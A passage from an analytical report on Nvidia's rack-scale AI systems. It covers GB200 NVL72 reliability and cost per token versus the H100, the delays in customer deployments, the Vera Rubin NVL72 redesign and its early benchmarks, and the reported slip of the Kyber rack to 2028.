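The second row probably makes the GB200 look slightly worse than it is, since H100 operators also keep spare servers and a spare tray can run small jobs. But the table leaves out the cost of engineers' time and of work lost when a training run crashes.

Patel and Nishball were confident that GB200 software would improve considerably by the end of 2025 and expected significant efficiency gains. Nvidia's results support this. On the largest model in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, Nvidia reported that the GB200 was three times as fast as Hopper and delivered nearly twice the performance per dollar. These figures fit SemiAnalysis's estimated cost ratio of 1.6, since 3 divided by 1.6 is about 1.9. Nvidia put the GB300 at more than four times Hopper's speed.

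A benchmark run is too short to capture the weeks that operators lose to faulty racks. But with a threefold speedup, two spare trays and H100s working 97 percent of the time, GB200 racks would have to be down more than 40 percent of the time before the H100 became the better buy.

### Much cheaper inference

The advantage is far larger in inference, the running of finished models. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of owning and running a GPU at $1.86 an hour for the GB200 and $1.17 for the H100, still a ratio of about 1.6. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* gives these costs per million tokens at 8-bit precision, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000:

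| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 NVL72 | H100 | H100 cost relative to GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.082 | $0.59 | 7 times |
| 77 | $0.091 | $1.45 | 16 times |
| 100 | $0.11 | $2.18 | 20 times |

The gap widens because the H100 can deliver such speeds only by serving very few people at once. DeepSeek R1 suits the rack because it is a large mixture-of-experts model. With MiniMax M3, however, SemiAnalysis found that eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers beat the 72-GPU racks, because the software that distributed requests was too slow.

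This doesn't establish how good the racks are for training. An inference service runs many copies of a model, and if one rack fails, the operator can send its users to another. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work on the same calculation and have to wait for each other, so a single fault can stop all of them until the operator restarts from the last checkpoint. Inference also forces the H100 into its least efficient mode when a user is waiting for the next token, which doesn't happen in training.

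Lockwood thinks that AI companies put up with failures in training because they expect trouble when they build something new, but that failures in inference cut directly into profit.

### When laboratories could train on it

In January 2025, The Information reported that the first racks to arrive were overheating and the links between their chips were failing, which delayed data centers for Microsoft and others. According to TrendForce, Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix, but OpenAI asked for Hopper chips there instead because of the delay.

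In February 2026, The Information, citing two Nvidia employees and one Meta employee, reported that OpenAI, Meta and their cloud providers had struggled to use the systems reliably for much of 2025. The sources said customers had been able to put earlier Nvidia chips to work within weeks. *NVIDIA Overcomes Deployment Hurdles with Key Clients for Blackwell AI Chips*, a fuller retelling by Deep News, adds that the problems limited OpenAI's and Meta's ability to train larger models. Restarting an interrupted run cost from thousands to millions of dollars. Sachin Katti, who works on infrastructure at OpenAI, disputed this account and said the work with Nvidia was going "exactly as planned".

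Cloud companies lost money while they waited, because customers start paying only when they use the chips. Oracle lost nearly $100 million renting out Blackwell chips in the three months to August 2025, according to a document cited in the same report. Nvidia gave some customers refunds and discounts. The GB300 also helped, because Nvidia had improved its cooling, materials and connectors. Customers including OpenAI switched some of their orders to it.

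The first signs of large-scale use came at the end of 2025. Deep News reported that xAI had about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips running in Memphis by October. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, and Nvidia said OpenAI had trained it on both Hopper and GB200 systems. GPT‑5.3‑Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first frontier model that its own developer described as trained on the GB200. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) states that the company designed the model for GB200 NVL72 systems, trained it with them and runs it on them. OpenAI did not disclose how many GPUs it used or whether it used the GB200 for every stage of training, though Nvidia said all of the training ran on the GB200.

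Later in 2026, Nvidia said in a post about GPT-5.5 that the first cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs had completed several large training runs. It praised the cluster's reliability but gave no failure rate.

These dates fit SemiAnalysis's statement in August that no large run had finished and that it expected the situation to improve by the end of the year. Lockwood counted more than a year between Microsoft's first working GB200 rack, in October 2024, and OpenAI's first model trained on such racks. Faults account for only part of that time, because Microsoft had very few racks at first, and training and testing a new model takes months on any hardware.

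In 2025, one forecaster used SemiAnalysis's information to estimate the size of the next training runs. Dylan Patel had said on a podcast that the largest site under construction for OpenAI and Microsoft that year could hold 300,000 GB200 chips. A SemiAnalysis aerial photograph showed two large buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. At 2 kW per chip, including cooling and networking, a 200-megawatt building holds 100,000 chips, so the two would hold 200,000. Each chip does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the site would equal about 500,000 H100s.

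The forecaster concluded that this was enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly seven times the estimate for xAI's Grok 3. At 40 percent utilization, the run would take about four months. The forecaster later expected Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The forecaster also thought laboratories would start training on Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, in late 2026 at the earliest and more likely in 2027.

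This forecaster did not think the NVL72 was unusually late. Factories and construction crews need many months, perhaps two years, to produce everything such data centers need, so most of the capacity always arrives long after the first racks. That explains why laboratories had to wait for racks, but not why, for much of 2025, OpenAI and Meta could not rely on the racks they had.

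## The Rubin roadmap and the reported Kyber delay, March 2025 to December 2026

In March 2025, while customers were still struggling with their first GB200 racks, Nvidia announced two successors to Blackwell. Rubin would arrive in 2026 in the same rack design as the GB200, which Nvidia calls Oberon. A larger version, Rubin Ultra, would follow in 2027 in a new, much denser rack called Kyber.

Rubin keeps Blackwell's basic layout of two full-size compute dies and eight stacks of memory. TSMC makes the dies with a newer process, and Nvidia moved the circuits for outside connections onto small separate dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that the move could free 20 to 30 percent of the main dies for arithmetic. Nvidia planned Rubin Ultra with four compute dies in a row and 1,024 GB of memory, more than 3.5 times as much as Rubin. A single interposer for that package would need almost eight times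 the area of one exposure, and the reported limit for CoWoS-L was six. Patel and colleagues therefore thought Nvidia would use two interposers.

Kyber turns the compute trays on their side, so they stand in the rack like books on a shelf. The 2025 design had 72 of these blades with two GPUs each, for a total of 144 GPUs. Power and cooling equipment would have to move into separate racks. Patel and colleagues thought Nvidia had announced Kyber two years early partly to give suppliers and data center builders time to prepare. The blades left too little room for a cable backplane like the GB200's, so a rigid circuit board would carry the links between GPUs and switches.

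### Two meanings of NVL144

The names of these racks are confusing because Nvidia changed how it counts GPUs and then changed back. Up to Blackwell, the number after "NVL" was the number of GPU packages. In March 2025, Nvidia started counting dies. A rack with 72 Rubin packages and the new Vera CPU became the NVL144, and a Kyber rack with 144 four-die packages became the NVL576. Patel and colleagues predicted that this would be "annoying for everyone to understand". Nvidia returned to counting packages in late December 2025, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), and confirmed the name Vera Rubin NVL72 at a trade show in January 2026.

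| System | GPU packages | Name in 2025 | Name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin, one Oberon rack | 72 | NVL144 | NVL72 |
| Rubin Ultra, one Kyber rack | 144 | NVL576 | NVL144 |
| Rubin Ultra, eight linked Oberon racks | 576 | none | NVL576 |

Articles from 2025 about the Vera Rubin NVL144 describe the rack that Nvidia shipped in 2026, but the NVL144 that SemiAnalysis reported as delayed in July 2026 is the Kyber rack.

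### A second version of the same rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72 has the same numbers of GPUs and CPUs as the GB200 rack and the same kind of copper backplane. Most of the changes are inside the compute tray, where thin cables were a second weak point in the GB200. They ran from the network cards at the back to the sockets at the front, and workers could easily scratch them or damage their ends while fitting them into the crowded space. Chu and colleagues call cables the major point of failure in assembling the GB200 and GB300.

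Nvidia removed these cables. The new tray's parts are modules that plug into a circuit board standing across the middle, and Huang said this cuts assembly from two hours to five minutes. The change was difficult because fast signals lose more strength in a circuit board than in a cable. Nvidia therefore moved the network cards to the front, so that their 200-gigabit signals travel only a short distance to the sockets. The long stretch, about 500 millimeters, now carries slower signals of 64 gigabits per second per lane. These still need more expensive board materials, but Chu and colleagues expected quicker assembly and fewer faulty trays to save more than the materials cost.

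Nvidia also wanted to double the speed of NVLink without doubling the number of backplane cables, since about 5,000 of them had already caused a lot of trouble. Each cable in the GB200 carries data in one direction, while each cable in Vera Rubin carries data both ways at once. If one end sends signal A and the other sends signal B, the wire carries A + B, and the receiver at the first end subtracts A to recover B. Even a slight delay in the subtracted copy can break the link. Engineers already used this method between dies less than 5 millimeters apart, but Nvidia is using it over a meter or more.

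Nvidia also added a stiffener to the GPU package to prevent warping, the suspected cause of the 2024 delay. It brought back removable memory for the CPU, which it had dropped from the GB300 along with the Cordelia board.

The new rack draws up to 220 kW, compared with 120 to 140 kW for the GB200 and GB300, and Nvidia doesn't offer a lower-density version spread over two racks. Customers can also replace fewer of its parts with their own designs.

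Nvidia changed some of Rubin's specifications between the announcement and the product. In 2025, it gave the chip's speed as 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. By 2026 the figure was 35 quadrillion, with 50 quadrillion possible only when the data contains many zeros that the hardware can skip. Nvidia also raised its memory bandwidth target from 13 TB/s to 22 TB/s to match AMD's MI450. Memory makers had trouble reaching that speed, and Chu and colleagues expected the first GPUs to get closer to 20 TB/s, which would still be 2.5 times Blackwell's bandwidth.

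### The first tests and the first sales

CoreWeave published the first speed tests of a Vera Rubin rack in July 2026. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared them with SemiAnalysis's own measurements of Blackwell. Its headline result was that Vera Rubin delivered 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt and 5 times its performance per dollar when running DeepSeek R1.

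The rest of the article doesn't support such a large gain for most uses. The factor of 5.4 is actually a comparison with the GB300, at 300 tokens per second for each user. The GB200 can't reach that speed at all, and the GB300 barely can, so its output there is very low. At ordinary speeds, Vera Rubin's lead is much smaller:

| Tokens per second for each user | Output per megawatt, compared with GB300 | Cost per token |
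|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2 times | GB200 costs about 1.5 times as much |
| 200 | about 4 times | GB200 costs about 3 times as much |
| 300 | 5.4 times | GB300 costs about 5 times as much |

By SemiAnalysis's estimate, a Vera Rubin GPU costs almost twice as much per hour to own and run as a GB200 GPU.

Nvidia claimed an even larger gain, with roughly ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous rack and about a tenth of the GB200's cost per token (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). CoreWeave's results show a tenfold gain only at about 150 tokens per second and only against a GB200 running software from 2025. A customer choosing between the systems in 2026 would get a much faster GB200.

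SemiAnalysis did not verify CoreWeave's results. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack from Dell that was not networked to other racks, so the tests can't show how a large training cluster would perform. The tests also used single questions and an old model. Ibarra and colleagues think these choices understate Rubin's advantage, since its faster memory should help most with larger models and longer texts. The tests used the whole backplane, and Ibarra and colleagues took the results as proof that it was working well, but the tests don't show whether it will keep working for months.

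Ibarra and colleagues expected Nvidia to increase production of Vera Rubin much faster than it had for the GB200, because the tray is simpler and Nvidia has already worked through many of the backplane's problems. The software should also be ready sooner. Programmers had to rewrite Hopper's most heavily optimized code for Blackwell, but Rubin can run Blackwell's code, so they only have to tune it.

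The first sales fit this forecast. Nvidia announced in November that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Vera Rubin's revenue at $20 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, compared with $11 billion for Blackwell in its first quarter. But Nvidia's data center revenue had tripled between those quarters, to $107.6 billion, so Vera Rubin made up about 19 percent of it, while Blackwell had made up about 31 percent.

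### The board inside Kyber

On July 5, 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that Nvidia had delayed the Kyber NVL144 by more than 12 months, to 2028. Huang had shown the rack on stage in March. SemiAnalysis blamed the delay on the midplane, the circuit board that replaces the cable backplane, which it said was still hard to manufacture.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) gives conflicting descriptions of this board, first as connecting eight Oberon racks, then as carrying the links between GPUs inside one Kyber rack. The second description matches the one SemiAnalysis published in March in *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026). The eight Oberon racks belong to the NVL576, a different system that would use optical links.

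By March 2026, the Kyber prototype had 36 compute blades with four GPUs each, in two groups of 18. Each group has its own midplane. Twelve switch blades, with 72 switch chips in total, connect to both midplanes. Each GPU has enough lanes (72) to connect to every switch chip, and each switch chip has enough (144) to connect to every GPU, so any two GPUs can communicate through a single switch, as in the GB200. With 72 GPUs attached, each midplane has to carry 72 × 72 = 5,184 lanes, as many as there are cables in a GB200 backplane. Kyber still needs some cables because the switch chips are too far from the midplane to reach it through a circuit board. Patel and colleagues noted that Nvidia would rework the prototype for Rubin Ultra.

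The widely cited figure of 78 layers comes from other analysts. Tom's Hardware and 龙's Chinese article on the posts, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, both repeat it. These analysts say a manufacturer has to press three 26-layer boards into a single board of nearly a square meter, with copper lines spaced no more than 25 micrometers apart and impedance that varies by no more than 5 percent.

Chu and colleagues' explanation of the Vera Rubin tray shows why such a board is hard to make. A fast signal loses energy to rough copper and the surrounding insulation. Part of it also reflects where the line passes between layers, and lines that run too close together interfere with each other. Quartz cloth reduces the loss in the insulation, but it costs several times as much as the best glass cloth and is harder to process, so more boards fail, and a single flaw could waste all the work on a board this large.

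Cables would bring back the problem Nvidia was trying to avoid. The analysts who gave the 78-layer figure estimated that a cabled Kyber rack would need more than 20,000 cables. With the two-way signaling that SemiAnalysis describes, it would need 144 × 72 = 10,368, still twice as many as an Oberon rack.

### No substitute in 2027

Nvidia had planned a stopgap called the NVL72x2, which would have placed two Oberon racks back to back and joined them with copper. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* cites SemiAnalysis as reporting that Nvidia cancelled it after cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden". Their reluctance is understandable given the trouble they had keeping single GB200 racks running.

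The NVL576 would be much larger, spanning eight racks, which is too far for copper to reach. Ordinary plug-in optical transceivers had made an earlier Blackwell version far too expensive, so Nvidia will probably use co-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light inside the switch chip's own package. In March, Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to build the NVL576 only in small numbers for testing, and to sell such systems in volume with Feynman, the generation after Rubin. In July, SemiAnalysis thought that even the test systems might be late. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source, says SemiAnalysis expects mass production in 2028–2029 because of faulty optical connections, difficulty joining the optics to the chips, and cost.

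SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra and kept only a two-die version with about half the performance. Tom's Hardware attributed the change to manufacturing concerns, which is plausible for such a large package. Even if Kyber arrived on time, each rack would have 288 dies instead of 576 and about half the computing power Nvidia had announced.

### Nvidia's reply

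Nvidia told Tom's Hardware "Our roadmap is intact" and would not say whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. DigiTimes treated Nvidia's response as a denial. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, wrote that Nvidia had denied a possible delay to 2028 and called its roadmap unchanged. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, added that Taiwanese suppliers didn't expect the problem to alter Nvidia's chip roadmap, its market dominance or server supply. The suppliers were judging the effects of a delay, so they could be right even if Kyber is late.

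On July 15, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the Kyber reports, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). In November, Colette Kress, then also interim chief executive, said "our roadmap is on track". Neither statement gives a date for Kyber, so, like Nvidia's August 2024 assurance about Blackwell, they don't rule out a delay.

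The evidence for the delay is also thin. The press reports all trace back to SemiAnalysis's posts. The other analysts' description of the board makes manufacturing trouble plausible, but it doesn't confirm that Kyber will take until 2028.

### What laboratories would lose

If SemiAnalysis is right, the largest NVLink domain that laboratories can buy in quantity in 2027 will still have 72 GPUs instead of 144. That is enough for most models. A Vera Rubin rack has about 20,700 GB of GPU memory and could hold almost 14 copies of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that takes up about 1,490 GB at roughly four bits per parameter. A laboratory would notice the limit mainly when serving a very large model at high speed or to many users with long texts, and would then have to accept higher costs or slower answers than Kyber might have allowed.

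Training depends more on the total number of GPUs, which a Kyber delay need not reduce. The reported delay does not include ordinary Vera Rubin racks, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to make up for the missing Kyber racks by selling many more Oberon racks, with both Rubin and Rubin Ultra. In March, Patel and colleagues described TSMC's 3-nanometer production as a limit on the industry's supply of AI chips, and memory was also scarce. Nvidia can put a die in an Oberon rack if it has no Kyber rack for it. However, laboratories would need more racks for the same number of GPUs, and those that had designed buildings around Kyber might have to change their plans.

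The Decoder reported that shares in Asian suppliers fell sharply, while The Next Web found that Nvidia's shares had barely moved.

The delay would also give Google and AMD an opportunity. SemiAnalysis named AMD's MI500X and Google's TPUv8i Broadfly as systems that could connect more chips than Rubin Ultra. AMD's chance is less certain than Google's, because Wccftech expects the MI500 only in the second half of 2027, which leaves laboratories little time to install it in large numbers before 2028. AMD also plans to rely heavily on co-packaged optics, so it could face the same problems that SemiAnalysis expects to hold back the NVL576. Google already had chips working together at rack scale before the GB200 existed.
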